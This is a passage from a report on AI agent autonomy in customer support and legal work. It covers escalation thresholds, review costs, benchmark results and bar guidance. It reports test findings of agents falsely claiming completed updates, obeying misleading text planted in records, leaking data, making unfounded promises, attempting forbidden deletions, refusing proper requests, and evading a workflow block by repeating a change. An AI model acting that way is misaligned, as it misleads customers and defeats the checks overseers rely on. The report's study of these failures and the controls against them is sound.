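A firm can also state the rule in terms of confidence. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold for an agent that can either act or hand the task to a person. The agent should escalate when its estimated chance of being right is below

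1 − (cost of the person's time / cost of an error).

For a $200 refund and a $3 review, the agent would have to be at least 98.5% sure to act alone. This is the earlier rule with a catch rate of 100%, because the paper assumes the person always gets the task right.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. It studies a junior agent that can pass a task to a senior one, and its threshold depends on q, the probability that the senior is right. Once the junior has no work left to do on the task, it should escalate if its confidence is below q minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If the senior is right 95% of the time, the threshold for the same refund is 93.5%. An agent that is 96% sure would have to ask under the first rule but not under the second, because it is more likely to be right than the senior is. The same reasoning applies when the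 agent would escalate to a tired clerk who decides each case from scratch.

Both rules depend on an accurate estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost. Suppose an agent handles 96% of a certain kind of $200 refund correctly but estimates 99%. It will act alone, at an expected loss of $8 per refund, when a perfect review would have cost $3. A firm can test for such problems with the paper's method, which varies how accurate the agent is and finds the level at which it escalates half the time. That level shows the threshold the agent applies in practice.

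A separate model can instead estimate whether an answer is correct. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, trains a second model to do this from signals such as the probability the first model gave its answer. The system then decides whether a person should review the answer by comparing the estimate with a threshold based on the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review. A bank could do the same if it had enough past decisions with known outcomes, but for rare actions such as large transfers, it may have very few known errors to learn from.

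The catch rate isn't fixed either, because reviewers tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer's reliability falls as escalations accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many cases it sends to the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors when 50 refunds arrive in a day, but 20% when 300 arrive. The shop chooses $214, the right threshold for a 70% catch rate. If that threshold sends the reviewer 300 refunds a day, the catch rate drops to 20% and the right threshold becomes $750. The shop may need to try several thresholds, or hire a second reviewer, before the threshold suits the catch rate that results from its workload.

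### What a review costs

*LLM Performance Predictors* calculates the cost of human review by multiplying the time spent by the hourly rate. At $30 an hour, a six-minute review costs $3. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A customer may not mind waiting an hour for a refund, but a shopper at a till won't wait a minute for a bank employee to approve a card payment.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of an agent's variable running costs, and tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, another 20 to 25%. The estimate is for a customer service task in banking, where risk specialists often do the checking. It excludes fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey attributes its cost figures to its own analysis and work with clients, but gives no sample or method for this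 one. The consultancy also advises companies on agent projects, and the figure supports its recommendation to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need review.

Oversight's share of the total cost also can't show whether a review is worth its price. If model prices fall while reviewers do the same work for the same pay, that share rises even though oversight costs the same.

McKinsey's other figures can be used to estimate roughly what a review costs. In one example, an agent signs up 2,500 new customers a year for $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number raises the cost to between $15,000 and $20,000, so the additional customers cost about $2 each. If 70 to 75% of that is oversight, and people review 10 to 20% of cases, as McKinsey expects when banks take on new customers, a single review costs roughly $7 to $15. This estimate combines figures from different tasks, so it only indicates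 the order of magnitude. At $10 per review, the shop's threshold with a careful reviewer would be about $714 instead of $214.

Asking about everything would remove much of the reason for having an agent. Microsoft accepts human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but points out that someone who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. Microsoft sells AI agents, so it has an interest in fewer approvals, but fewer approvals make sense when errors are small and recoverable. If the shop reviewed every $20 refund, it would spend $3 each time to save an average of 28 cents.

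### Where a threshold fails

Firms rarely know p well, so the threshold the formula gives is imprecise. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 refunds and finds two errors. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25% to 7%, which puts the threshold between about $1,700 and $60. Ordinary test cases are also a poor guide to how the agent will handle requests that a fraudster has written to deceive it. It makes sense to start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence accumulates.

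Some losses have no agreed price, or fall on someone else. The agent's user lost nothing when the gym member lost a place, and a bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses nothing that it can see. A firm that calculates L from its own books will therefore ask too rarely about the actions that harm other people most. It could add an estimate of their losses, but for some actions it is simpler to ignore the formula and either require approval every time or prohibit the action. The consultancy Bain & Company recommends requiring approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Prohibition suits actions that the agent never needs, such as changing its own permissions, and takes no reviewer time.

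People can split a request to stay under a limit. A customer who knows that the shop reviews refunds above $214 can ask for three refunds of $200 instead of one of $600. An agent may also split a payment on its own if the payment system rejects one large payment but accepts several small ones. The shop can address this with a cumulative cap, such as $214 per customer in any 30 days. A fraudster with ten accounts could still get around the cap, so the shop might also add up refunds by payment card or delivery address.

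Repeated faults are more dangerous, because the formula covers only one action at a time. For a single $200 refund, a careful review saves $2.80 on average and costs $3, so the shop lets the agent act alone. If a change to the returns policy confuses the agent and it wrongly grants 1,000 of these refunds, the shop loses $200,000, even though no single refund reaches the threshold. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* warns that an agent could make thousands of transactions overnight.

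Caps on speed and total value limit this kind of loss. If the agent needs approval to pay out more than $10,000 a day, the fault costs the shop at most $10,000 before someone has to look. The cap has to be higher than the shop's normal daily refunds, or staff will get used to lifting it. Bain also recommends circuit breakers, which halt the agent when something goes wrong, and automatic rollback of its changes. Rollback works for a booking or a database entry, but not for money a customer has already withdrawn.

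A slow fault may never reach a cap. If the agent wrongly grants ten refunds a day, they will be hard to notice among the correct ones, but random sampling can find them. Suppose the shop reviews a random 2% of all refunds below the threshold, and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. On average, it will catch the fault after about 71 wrong refunds, or roughly $14,000, instead of after 1,000. The sampling costs only six cents per refund, averaged over all of them. The sample has to be random because a sample of suspicious-looking refunds would miss errors that look normal. Reviewers can check the refunds after they have gone out, so customers don't have to wait.

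### Saving the extra checks for difficult requests

A firm can reduce the cost of review by screening every action cheaply and sending only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses such a screen in a system where a language model does the full review, but the arithmetic is the same for a human reviewer. If a share π of actions is wrong, and the screen flags a share r of the wrong actions and a share f of the correct ones, the share that goes to review is

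π × r + (1 − π) × f.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 refunds are wrong, and the screen flags 80% of wrong refunds and 10% of correct ones. The reviewer then receives 160 wrong refunds and 980 correct ones. At $3 each, these reviews cost $3,420, compared with $30,000 for reviewing every refund. But the reviewer never sees the 40 wrong refunds that the screen misses. If the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong refunds they do see, they stop 112 of the 160, so the whole system catches 56% of errors instead of 70%.

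Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, tested a more selective screen for customer service agents. They looked for requests in which several demands interact, such as "exchange it if the item is available, otherwise refund me". An agent may forget the second half of that request, or cancel an order it still needed to change.

In this system, the agent's own model labels the conversation simple or complex after each customer message. Simple conversations continue as usual. A conversation labelled complex stays on a slower path until it ends. On that path, the agent may ask the customer to resolve a conflict, and it must stop before every change to the firm's records. The same model then takes more time to check that the change concerns the right order, respects everything the customer asked for and wouldn't block a later step. It can confirm the change, correct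 it, ask the customer or abandon it, and no employee is involved at any point.

Chen and colleagues ran the system on 114 simulated retail tasks, with another language model playing the customer. They ran each task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs left the shop's records correct and gave the customer the necessary information. They also had a model read transcripts of the ordinary agent's runs, and it identified 61 tasks with requests whose demands conflicted or interacted. The table shows how many tasks passed before and after they added the new system. The figures for the other 53 tasks are the totals minus the figures for these 61.

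| Simulated customer and agent | Conflicting requests (61) | Other requests (53) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

The system did better on conflicting requests in all three set-ups. In two airline set-ups, it passed 13 of 20 such requests, up from 9 in one and 11 in the other. It also passed more of the 50 airline tasks overall in both.

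The fall from 48 to 36 is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine requests dilute the benefit, but dilution could only shrink an average gain, not turn it into a loss. The extra checks can't have caused the fall directly, because the system sent none of these 53 retail tasks to the slower path. Chance or some other difference between the two versions must be responsible. If chance can produce a 12-task difference, it could also explain some of the smaller gains.

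The way they selected the conflicting requests may have contributed, because the transcripts came from the same runs that supply the "before" figures. If runs that went wrong were more likely to look like conflicts, the tasks selected as conflicting would tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, and the others would tend to get worse. A new set of "before" runs would show whether this happened.

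Individual cases give better evidence that the checks can help. In one task, the customer wanted to cancel one order and then change a laptop order, paying with a particular card. The ordinary agent treated the two requests as one update. On the slower path, the agent finished the cancellation, then checked the laptop order and the card before changing the order. Eight tasks went from failing to passing with the slower path. Their conversations took an average of 74 seconds instead of 36 and used about twice as many tool calls, but customers sent an average of only 7 messages, up from 6.3.

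Most of the retail conflicts appeared partway through the conversation, for example when the agent looked up an order and found that the preferred item was out of stock. A shop that sorts requests only by their opening message would miss these conflicts.

An obvious weakness of the check is that the same model proposes the change and reviews it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may repeat its own blind spots and favour its own output. A shop could have an employee do the check instead. The workload would be small, since the system in the first retail set-up sent only 29 of 456 conversations (about 6%) to the slower path. But 40 of the 61 conflicting requests never reached that path in any of their four runs, so the employee would not have seen them.

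## What should a customer support agent be allowed to do alone?

Most mistakes at a shop's support desk are small and can be fixed, so an AI agent there can do a lot alone. How much it can do alone depends on which mistakes it tends to make and whether software can stop them.

### Typical errors

Suppose a customer wants to return a coat. The agent might refund the wrong amount or promise a discount the shop hasn't authorised. If it skips the identity check, it might send a refund or a new delivery address to a stranger. It might also open the wrong record and reveal another customer's details, or refuse a refund the shop owes.

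Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tried to provoke errors of this kind. In October 2026 they ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks in a simulated company, which recorded every change an agent attempted without carrying any out. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one and made the final decision. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained at least one violation.

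| Violation | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 290 | Telling a clinic that a patient's record is updated after the system refused the update |
| Following misleading text in the records | 266 | Treating a customer's comment that a credit was approved as an approval |
| Sending sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 | Giving a customer the company's internal risk score |
| Promise without a basis | 93 | Offering a refund that the contract doesn't allow |
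| Action against policy | 13 | Trying to delete records that the company must keep |
| Refusing a proper request | 7 | Declining to report a credit that staff did approve |

A shop shouldn't expect rates this high on an ordinary day, because most of the tasks contained a trap. The test also runs on a commercial product, Era by Eon, so its makers have an interest in showing that such tests are needed. The differences between models are still informative. On refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in 18 runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a violation in 12 of 18. On tasks with confidential fields and planted documents, Astra had 12 violations in 36 runs and Opus had 3. A shop therefore can't assume that a model with a good overall score will handle refunds well.

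### Liability and access to a person

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. A customer had asked about bereavement fares, and the chatbot said he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

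That chatbot only answered questions, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that can act, because a customer has no way to know that one part of a company's website is less reliable than another. If the shop's agent tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, the shop may have to honour that deadline, although the decision doesn't bind other courts.

Some customers also have a legal right to reach a person. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally lets people have a person intervene when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Since June 2026, a separate directive on financial services sold at a distance has let customers of firms that use online tools such as chatbots ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Neither law covers an ordinary dispute about a coat,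 so a shop often has to decide when to offer a person.

### Success on every try

The best-known test of support agents is τ-bench (tau-bench). A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Τ bench*, a reference page on systems-analysis.ru. A later version, τ²-bench, adds telecom support, in which the customer also has to take actions, such as changing a phone setting.

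A single try is weak evidence of reliability, so the test also measures *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent tries at the same task. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on each try, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

That calculation assumes every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its average and its pass^8 are then both 90%. This agent is much easier to supervise, because the shop can find the kind of request it fails on and send all requests of that kind to a person.

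To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. They then average over the tasks. With three successes in four runs, a task scores 75% for one try, 50% for two and zero for four.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, report these τ²-bench scores for GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2026:

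| Type of support | One try | All four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 46% |
| Retail | 80% | 60% |
| Telecom | 38% | 19% |

Agents sometimes fail such tests because the tests contain errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. The maintainers of τ-bench released corrected tasks in March 2026.

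On the remaining 26 tasks and a second, more general test, Rabanser and colleagues measured four things about 15 models:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and rephrased requests.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
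- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

To measure the consistency of results, they ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

Princeton's public results page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* listed 13 agents in March 2026. The most reliable succeeded in 83% of runs and scored 0.77 for consistency of results. Another succeeded in 65% of runs but scored only 0.31. An agent that succeeded in just 32% scored 0.69, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

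The best agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke a rule in 2% of its runs. At 500 conversations a day, that rate would mean ten conversations with a violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model they tested, which is a good reason to have ordinary software calculate the amounts.

A shop that escalates only when the agent is unsure would miss many of the agent's errors. In random pairs of one successful and one failed run, the most reliable agent was more confident about the successful one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

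### When the right result hides a wrong procedure

An agent can update the database correctly and still treat the customer improperly. Suppose a customer reports to her bank a card payment she didn't make. If the bank wants her to confirm the report in writing, Regulation E, a United States rule on electronic payments, requires it to tell her so at the time and give her the address. An agent could file the dispute correctly without giving her this notice. If she doesn't know she has to write, she may lose the right to have the money back while the bank investigates.

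Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *CXBENCH* to explain a test that grades the result and the procedure separately. The test has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications, utilities and government benefits. The researchers turned regulations into 53 *rule cards*, each stating a duty and the evidence of it that should appear in the conversation. Code checks matters such as the order of events, and a language model judges wording, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise.

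In 840 runs by seven models, the agents reached the right result 69% of the time, but followed the procedure as well only 14% of the time. In banking the figures were 94% and 6%. The ranking of the models also changed:

| Model | Right result | Right result and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
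| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash ties for first place when models are judged only on results, but falls to fifth when procedure is included. GPT-5.4 rises from fifth to second. Many of the gaps are small, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant.

The runs outside the 14% that passed didn't necessarily break the law, because a run fails if it misses any requirement, however minor, and some requirements come from company procedure. For example, one common insurance failure was checking a caller's authority before reading the policy summary. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the rule cards. The language-model judge also makes mistakes, but they probably don't exaggerate the problem, because on 120 runs that the researchers used to refine it, the judge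 passed 33 and a human expert passed 27.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found a similar gap when they regraded τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. Depending on the model and the type of support, between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes contained a violation, such as misstating the policy. GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the agents, so the exact figures are uncertain, but two different methods have now found this kind of gap.

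Software can guarantee some steps. In CXBENCH's normal arrangement, the agent only drafts a dispute, and the system files it after the customer confirms the details. When GPT-5.4 could file disputes itself, its score for result and procedure together fell from 21% to under 1%. Most of that fall came from rules against filing directly. Without those rules, it scored 18%, and chance could explain the remaining difference. The control ensures that the customer confirms the dispute, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to give the notice about written confirmation.

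### Unclear return policies

A procedure can't be clearer than the policy behind it. Amazon's return policy accepts items in "unused condition", but it is unclear whether a coat worn once indoors counts as unused. For *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around such ambiguities and combined each with ten simulated customers. The agent could end a case with, for example, a full or partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal or a handover to a person.

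All four models chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of the 400 scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%. Part of this disagreement arises because each model's own choices vary between runs. When the researchers repeated a sample of scenarios, two runs of the same model agreed between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. Two customers with identical worn coats could therefore get different answers from the same agent.

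Agents that developers gave a "very helpful" persona also refused fewer refunds than those given a "direct" one, so a change that seems to affect only tone can change who gets a refund. The customer's personality had a slight effect too, with agreeable customers doing worse than anxious or outgoing ones.

Human annotators disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible, so passing every unclear case to staff wouldn't make decisions consistent by itself. Writing down the answers to recurring questions would help more, for example that trying a coat on indoors doesn't count as use. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, the agents' policy scores rose by a modest 0.26 on a five-point scale. Those scores measure how well the agents followed the policy, not whether they agreed.

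### Customers who push, and customers who give up

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how a customer's behaviour affects the outcome. The customer support part has 132 cases, and the agent must escalate in 34 of them. Each case runs once with each of eight kinds of simulated customer, including one who gets frustrated by a refusal and one who gives up early, and three times with a neutral customer. That makes 1,452 conversations for each of 20 models.

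The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 94% of its conversations correctly, compared with 88% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86% for Claude Opus 5.5, 83% for GPT-6 Astra and 23% for MiniMax M3. To count as correct, a conversation needed the right decision, the required look-ups and the right ending. Many weaker models made the right decision but skipped a required look-up, usually of the customer's membership level, which often didn't affect the answer. They rarely skipped identity checks.

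Pressure from customers had little effect on the agents' decisions. Across the 14 models that Deng and colleagues analysed in detail, agents made a wrong decision in 8.3% of conversations with the neutral customer and in 7.7% to 11.5% with the other customers. Customer frustration barely changed how often the agents completed a case.

Customers who gave up early were a bigger problem. When a case requires escalation, the agent should take a callback number and notify a manager. These customers said "never mind" after the refusal, and many agents let them go without doing either. In the 34 cases that require escalation, completion fell from 72% with the neutral customer to 48% with the customer who gave up early. A shop that counts complaints would miss this failure because these customers have stopped asking.

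Agents made the opposite mistake, escalating unnecessarily, with customers who wanted reasons. These customers asked why the problem had happened after the agent had approved and carried out their request. In approval cases where the policy allowed escalation after a refusal, agents unnecessarily passed 31% of them to a manager, compared with 4% of neutral customers. The agent needs to know when a case is finished as well as when to hand it over.

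All of these customers were language models following a description, so real people may behave differently. A shop could check the result about early departures by sampling conversations that end soon after a refusal.

### Whether structured workflows help

Many of these failures involve a missed step, so a natural remedy is to guide the agent through the steps. Kang, Yu and Hwang's PolicyGuide system turns a company's policy into a chart of required steps. Each time the customer writes, a second model compares the conversation with the chart, finds the first missing step and prompts the agent to do it. The software blocks the agent from changing a record too early.

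With GPT-5.4, this raised the average chance of succeeding in all four tries from 42% to 62%. Nearly all of the gain came from telecom (19% to 61%) and airline support (46% to 62%). Retail rose only from 60% to 61%, which could be random variation. Telecom support has long sequences of diagnosis and repair, while many retail tasks need only a few checks.

Giving the agent the chart without the second model helped much less, and in a smaller retail test it made results worse. When simulated customers lied to get airline changes they weren't entitled to, they succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with the separate check, compared with 20% when the agent worked without guidance.

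The airline results also show why blocking bad actions isn't enough. Without guidance, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four tries on 75% of the tasks where it should refuse a change, but on only 19% of those where it should make one. A simpler guard that checks each change just before it happens raised success on the refusal tasks to 100% but left the other tasks at 19%. PolicyGuide raised success to 92% on the refusal tasks and 35% on the others. A firm that measures only forbidden changes would prefer the simpler guard, even though many customers would still not get the changes they were owed.

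PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, and an agent can get past its block by ignoring the correction and immediately repeating the same change. For refunds, a shop would need a block that stays in place.

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested a different system, which shows the agent one step of a procedure at a time, with only the tools for that step. They used JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. With the system, GPT-4o's average score for following the procedure rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The score was 0.87 with or without the system when everything went to plan, but the system raised it from 0.51 to 0.86 when a tool failed, and from 0.31 to 0.53 when the customer left out information. In both of these situations, agents without the system often carried on when they should have stopped.

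GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which runs such workflows in its clients' contact centres. But PolicyGuide, which tested newer models, also found that workflows help most when a task has many steps or something goes wrong.

### A sample profile

The shop's profile could place the agent at tier T3, where it handles whole cases and asks for help when a set trigger occurs. The agent's operating domain would be orders and returns from retail customers in one country. The numbers below are starting points that the shop should adjust after testing.

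| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed alone | Read the orders of a customer whose identity the software has verified | Models in the tests by Sadon and colleagues often sent data to the wrong audience |
| Allowed alone | Explain the returns policy and link to the current text | Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer |
| Allowed alone | Refund up to $200 to the original card when a written rule clearly applies, with the amount calculated by the order system | Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong amounts were the most common violation; the limit is just under the $214 approval threshold worked out earlier |
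| Allowed alone | Draft a change to an order, which the software submits once the customer confirms it | In Yu and colleagues' test, this control guaranteed confirmation |
| Needs approval | Larger refunds, goodwill credits and exceptions to the policy | Models made promises that nothing in the records supported |
| Needs approval | Refusing a refund when no written rule settles the case | Repeated runs of one model often disagreed in Borkakoty and colleagues' test |
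| Prohibited | Opening other customers' records or internal scores | The agent can't disclose what it can't read |
| Prohibited | Accepting a customer's message or a comment on a ticket as proof of approval | Models followed misleading text in 266 runs |
| Prohibited | Telling a customer that something is done before the system confirms it | False claims were the most common violation in the simulated company |
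| Floor | No disclosure and no change without an identity check in 300 varied test runs | A fault that occurs in 1% of runs would probably appear |
| Floor | For each kind of request, 30 test runs in a row with the right result and procedure | Average scores hide inconsistent results and missed steps |
| Escalation trigger | The customer asks for a person | Some customers have a legal right to one, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide to its errors |
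| Escalation trigger | A tool fails, or the customer can't supply information that the agent needs | Agents in Balaji and colleagues' test often carried on regardless |
| Escalation trigger | The policy requires a handover, even if the customer says "never mind" | Agents let such customers go in Deng and colleagues' test |

Software can enforce most of the rules about records and money. It has less control over what the agent writes, so the refund system should send its own confirmations, and the shop should read a sample of conversations, including refusals that nobody complained about.

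The agent may handle a kind of request alone only if it gets every run right in a test of at least 30 runs. With 30 runs, an agent that is right 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of passing, while one that is right 99% of the time has a 74% chance. If the agent passes on late deliveries but fails on exchanges, the shop can let it handle late deliveries and send every exchange to a person. The shop can add exchanges later if a new model or a better workflow passes the same test.

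## What must a lawyer check when an agent does legal work?

A shop can usually fix its support agent's mistakes with a refund or an apology, but a mistake in legal work may make the client lose the case. A lawyer can give an agent much of the work but remains personally responsible for all of it, so a legal profile has to state what the lawyer will check and when.

In the United States, each state licenses its own lawyers and sets its own rules of conduct. Most states adapt theirs from model rules by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional body. The ABA and the state bars also publish opinions on how the rules apply to new situations. The opinions are usually advisory, but a lawyer who ignored one would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know how the rules applied.

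### Five professional duties

| Duty | What it requires | How an agent could cause a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knowing the law, and understanding a tool well enough to judge its work | A lawyer adopts a research memo without realising that the agent never searched recent decisions |
| Confidentiality | Protecting what clients and would-be clients disclose | An agent with access to every file uses one client's documents in another client's letter |
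| Supervision | Making sure that staff and suppliers act within the lawyer's own obligations | A paralegal sends out the agent's draft before any lawyer has read it |
| Candour to the court | Not misleading a judge about the facts or the law, and correcting false statements | A brief cites a judgment that doesn't exist |
| No unlicensed practice | Leaving legal advice and representation to licensed people | A chatbot on a firm's website tells a visitor that she has a strong claim |

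An agent can breach several of these duties in one run. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a guide to best practices under the state's existing rules of conduct, describes an agent that notices a new case file and drafts a response to the other side's request for documents. It then emails the draft to the client, enters the filing deadline in the calendar and updates the case records, all without a lawyer's involvement. If the draft misstates the law, the client has received bad legal advice. If the agent also entered the wrong deadline, the firm may not find out until it has missed the real one.

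### State guidance on agents

California's guidance covers agents in the most detail. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to address them, and in May 2026 the bar's trustees approved its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under it, a lawyer must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file court papers without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". The bar doesn't define "meaningful", but it says that an agent with more autonomy needs more oversight and that lawyers should reassess a system when its model changes.

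The guidance is more definite about courts. An agent must not file documents by itself, communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf. A firm can enforce most of these rules by not giving the agent a login to the court's filing system. The bar also wants firms to limit which files an agent can open, since an agent connected to a firm's email and document store could expose one client's secrets while working for another.

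The Alabama State Bar recommends a documented human check before an agent takes any action on a client's matter. Taken literally, that is stricter than tier T2, where a person approves only material actions, because even adding a note to the firm's own records would need a check. The bar also advises firms to audit the agent's activity logs and to write down which tasks it may do alone, a list that can serve as the start of a profile.

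Alabama's guidance reprints ten "commandments" that one lawyer has proposed building into legal agents. One is that they "shall not hallucinate" (invent facts or sources). No instruction can guarantee that they won't, and the bar agrees that such rules don't replace a lawyer's oversight.

The Oregon State Bar's opinion *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) answers "Yes, qualified" to whether lawyers may use chatbots for *client intake*, the first contact between a firm and someone who may become a client. In the bar's example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of signing up a client. The agent might collect the person's details, draft an engagement letter and send it without asking anyone. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the letter could create duties to a client the lawyer never meant to accept.

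If a visitor tells a firm's chatbot something significant about a dispute, the firm may be unable to represent the other side, even if the visitor never hires the firm. The Oregon State Bar therefore recommends that the system notify a responsible lawyer of every such conversation, and that the lawyer approve any action before the agent takes it on its own. Trained staff may do the first review. The bar also tells firms to add the visitor promptly to the records they use to detect conflicts of interest.

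Alabama compares AI to a non-lawyer assistant, such as a paralegal, whose work a lawyer reviews. Oregon, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), treats the lawyer as supervising the company that supplies the agent. A firm needs to do both. Even an agent from a carefully chosen supplier can put a wrong date in a letter, so a lawyer needs to review its drafts. The firm also needs to check whether the supplier uses client data to train its model, which the drafts won't reveal.

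Other bars are now writing rules for agents. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, include a separate guideline on AI systems authorised to act. Under a proposed Florida advisory opinion, agents should never take depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. California would allow some of this work under supervision.

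### How much must a lawyer verify?

Everyone in this debate agrees that lawyers must check AI's work. According to the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if the summaries were accurate in an earlier test on a smaller set. The ABA also accepts less checking of a tool designed for legal work, particularly when the lawyer has good experience with it.

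The best argument for this approach is that clients pay for the checking. Alabama lets lawyers bill the time they spend reviewing an AI draft, so a lawyer who had to reread every contract might charge almost as much as one who worked without AI.

However, a test can find no errors even when some of the agent's summaries are wrong. Suppose a lawyer compares 100 summaries with the original contracts and finds no errors. If 3% of all the summaries were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result, so the lawyer can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 3%. Among another 900 contracts, as many as 27 summaries could be wrong. That may be good enough for a first survey of a company's contracts, but not for deciding whether any of them lets a major customer leave.

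Trust in specialised tools is also open to question. LawSnap's *AI Professional Ethics* (2026), a website that tracks ethics opinions, reports sharp criticism that the ABA's position contradicts research cited in its own opinion. In that research, a 2024 Stanford University study, AI tools that leading legal research companies had built for lawyers hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

California first proposed a stricter rule in March 2026. The draft would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client. LawNext covered the proposal in *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The argument for such a rule is that lawyers are poorly placed to decide when a tool needs less checking. They rarely know its error rate, and the State Bar of California warns that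 AI's confident, human-sounding answers encourage too much trust. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one that lets lawyers decide how much to check.

Stephens (2026, *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*) objects that the draft rules don't suit a system that works through many steps. A lawyer might ask an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and write a reply. If "output" means only the finished reply, the lawyer may miss earlier mistakes. If it means every intermediate result, the lawyer has to redo the work. Stephens works for a company that sells services to lawyers, which gives him a reason to prefer lighter rules, but the dilemma is real. If an agent makes 20 decisions and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is still 18%.

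Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, rejects both extremes. Morris, a California lawyer writing in a personal capacity, would make review depend on:

- how important the task is;
- how much autonomy and access the system has;
- whether the lawyer can trace its sources;
- whether the result leaves the firm;
- whether anyone can reverse it;
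- what harm an error could do.

These are close to the properties that determine an agent's operational risk in any setting. But two careful lawyers could apply them to the same task and reach different answers, which is a weakness in a disciplinary rule.

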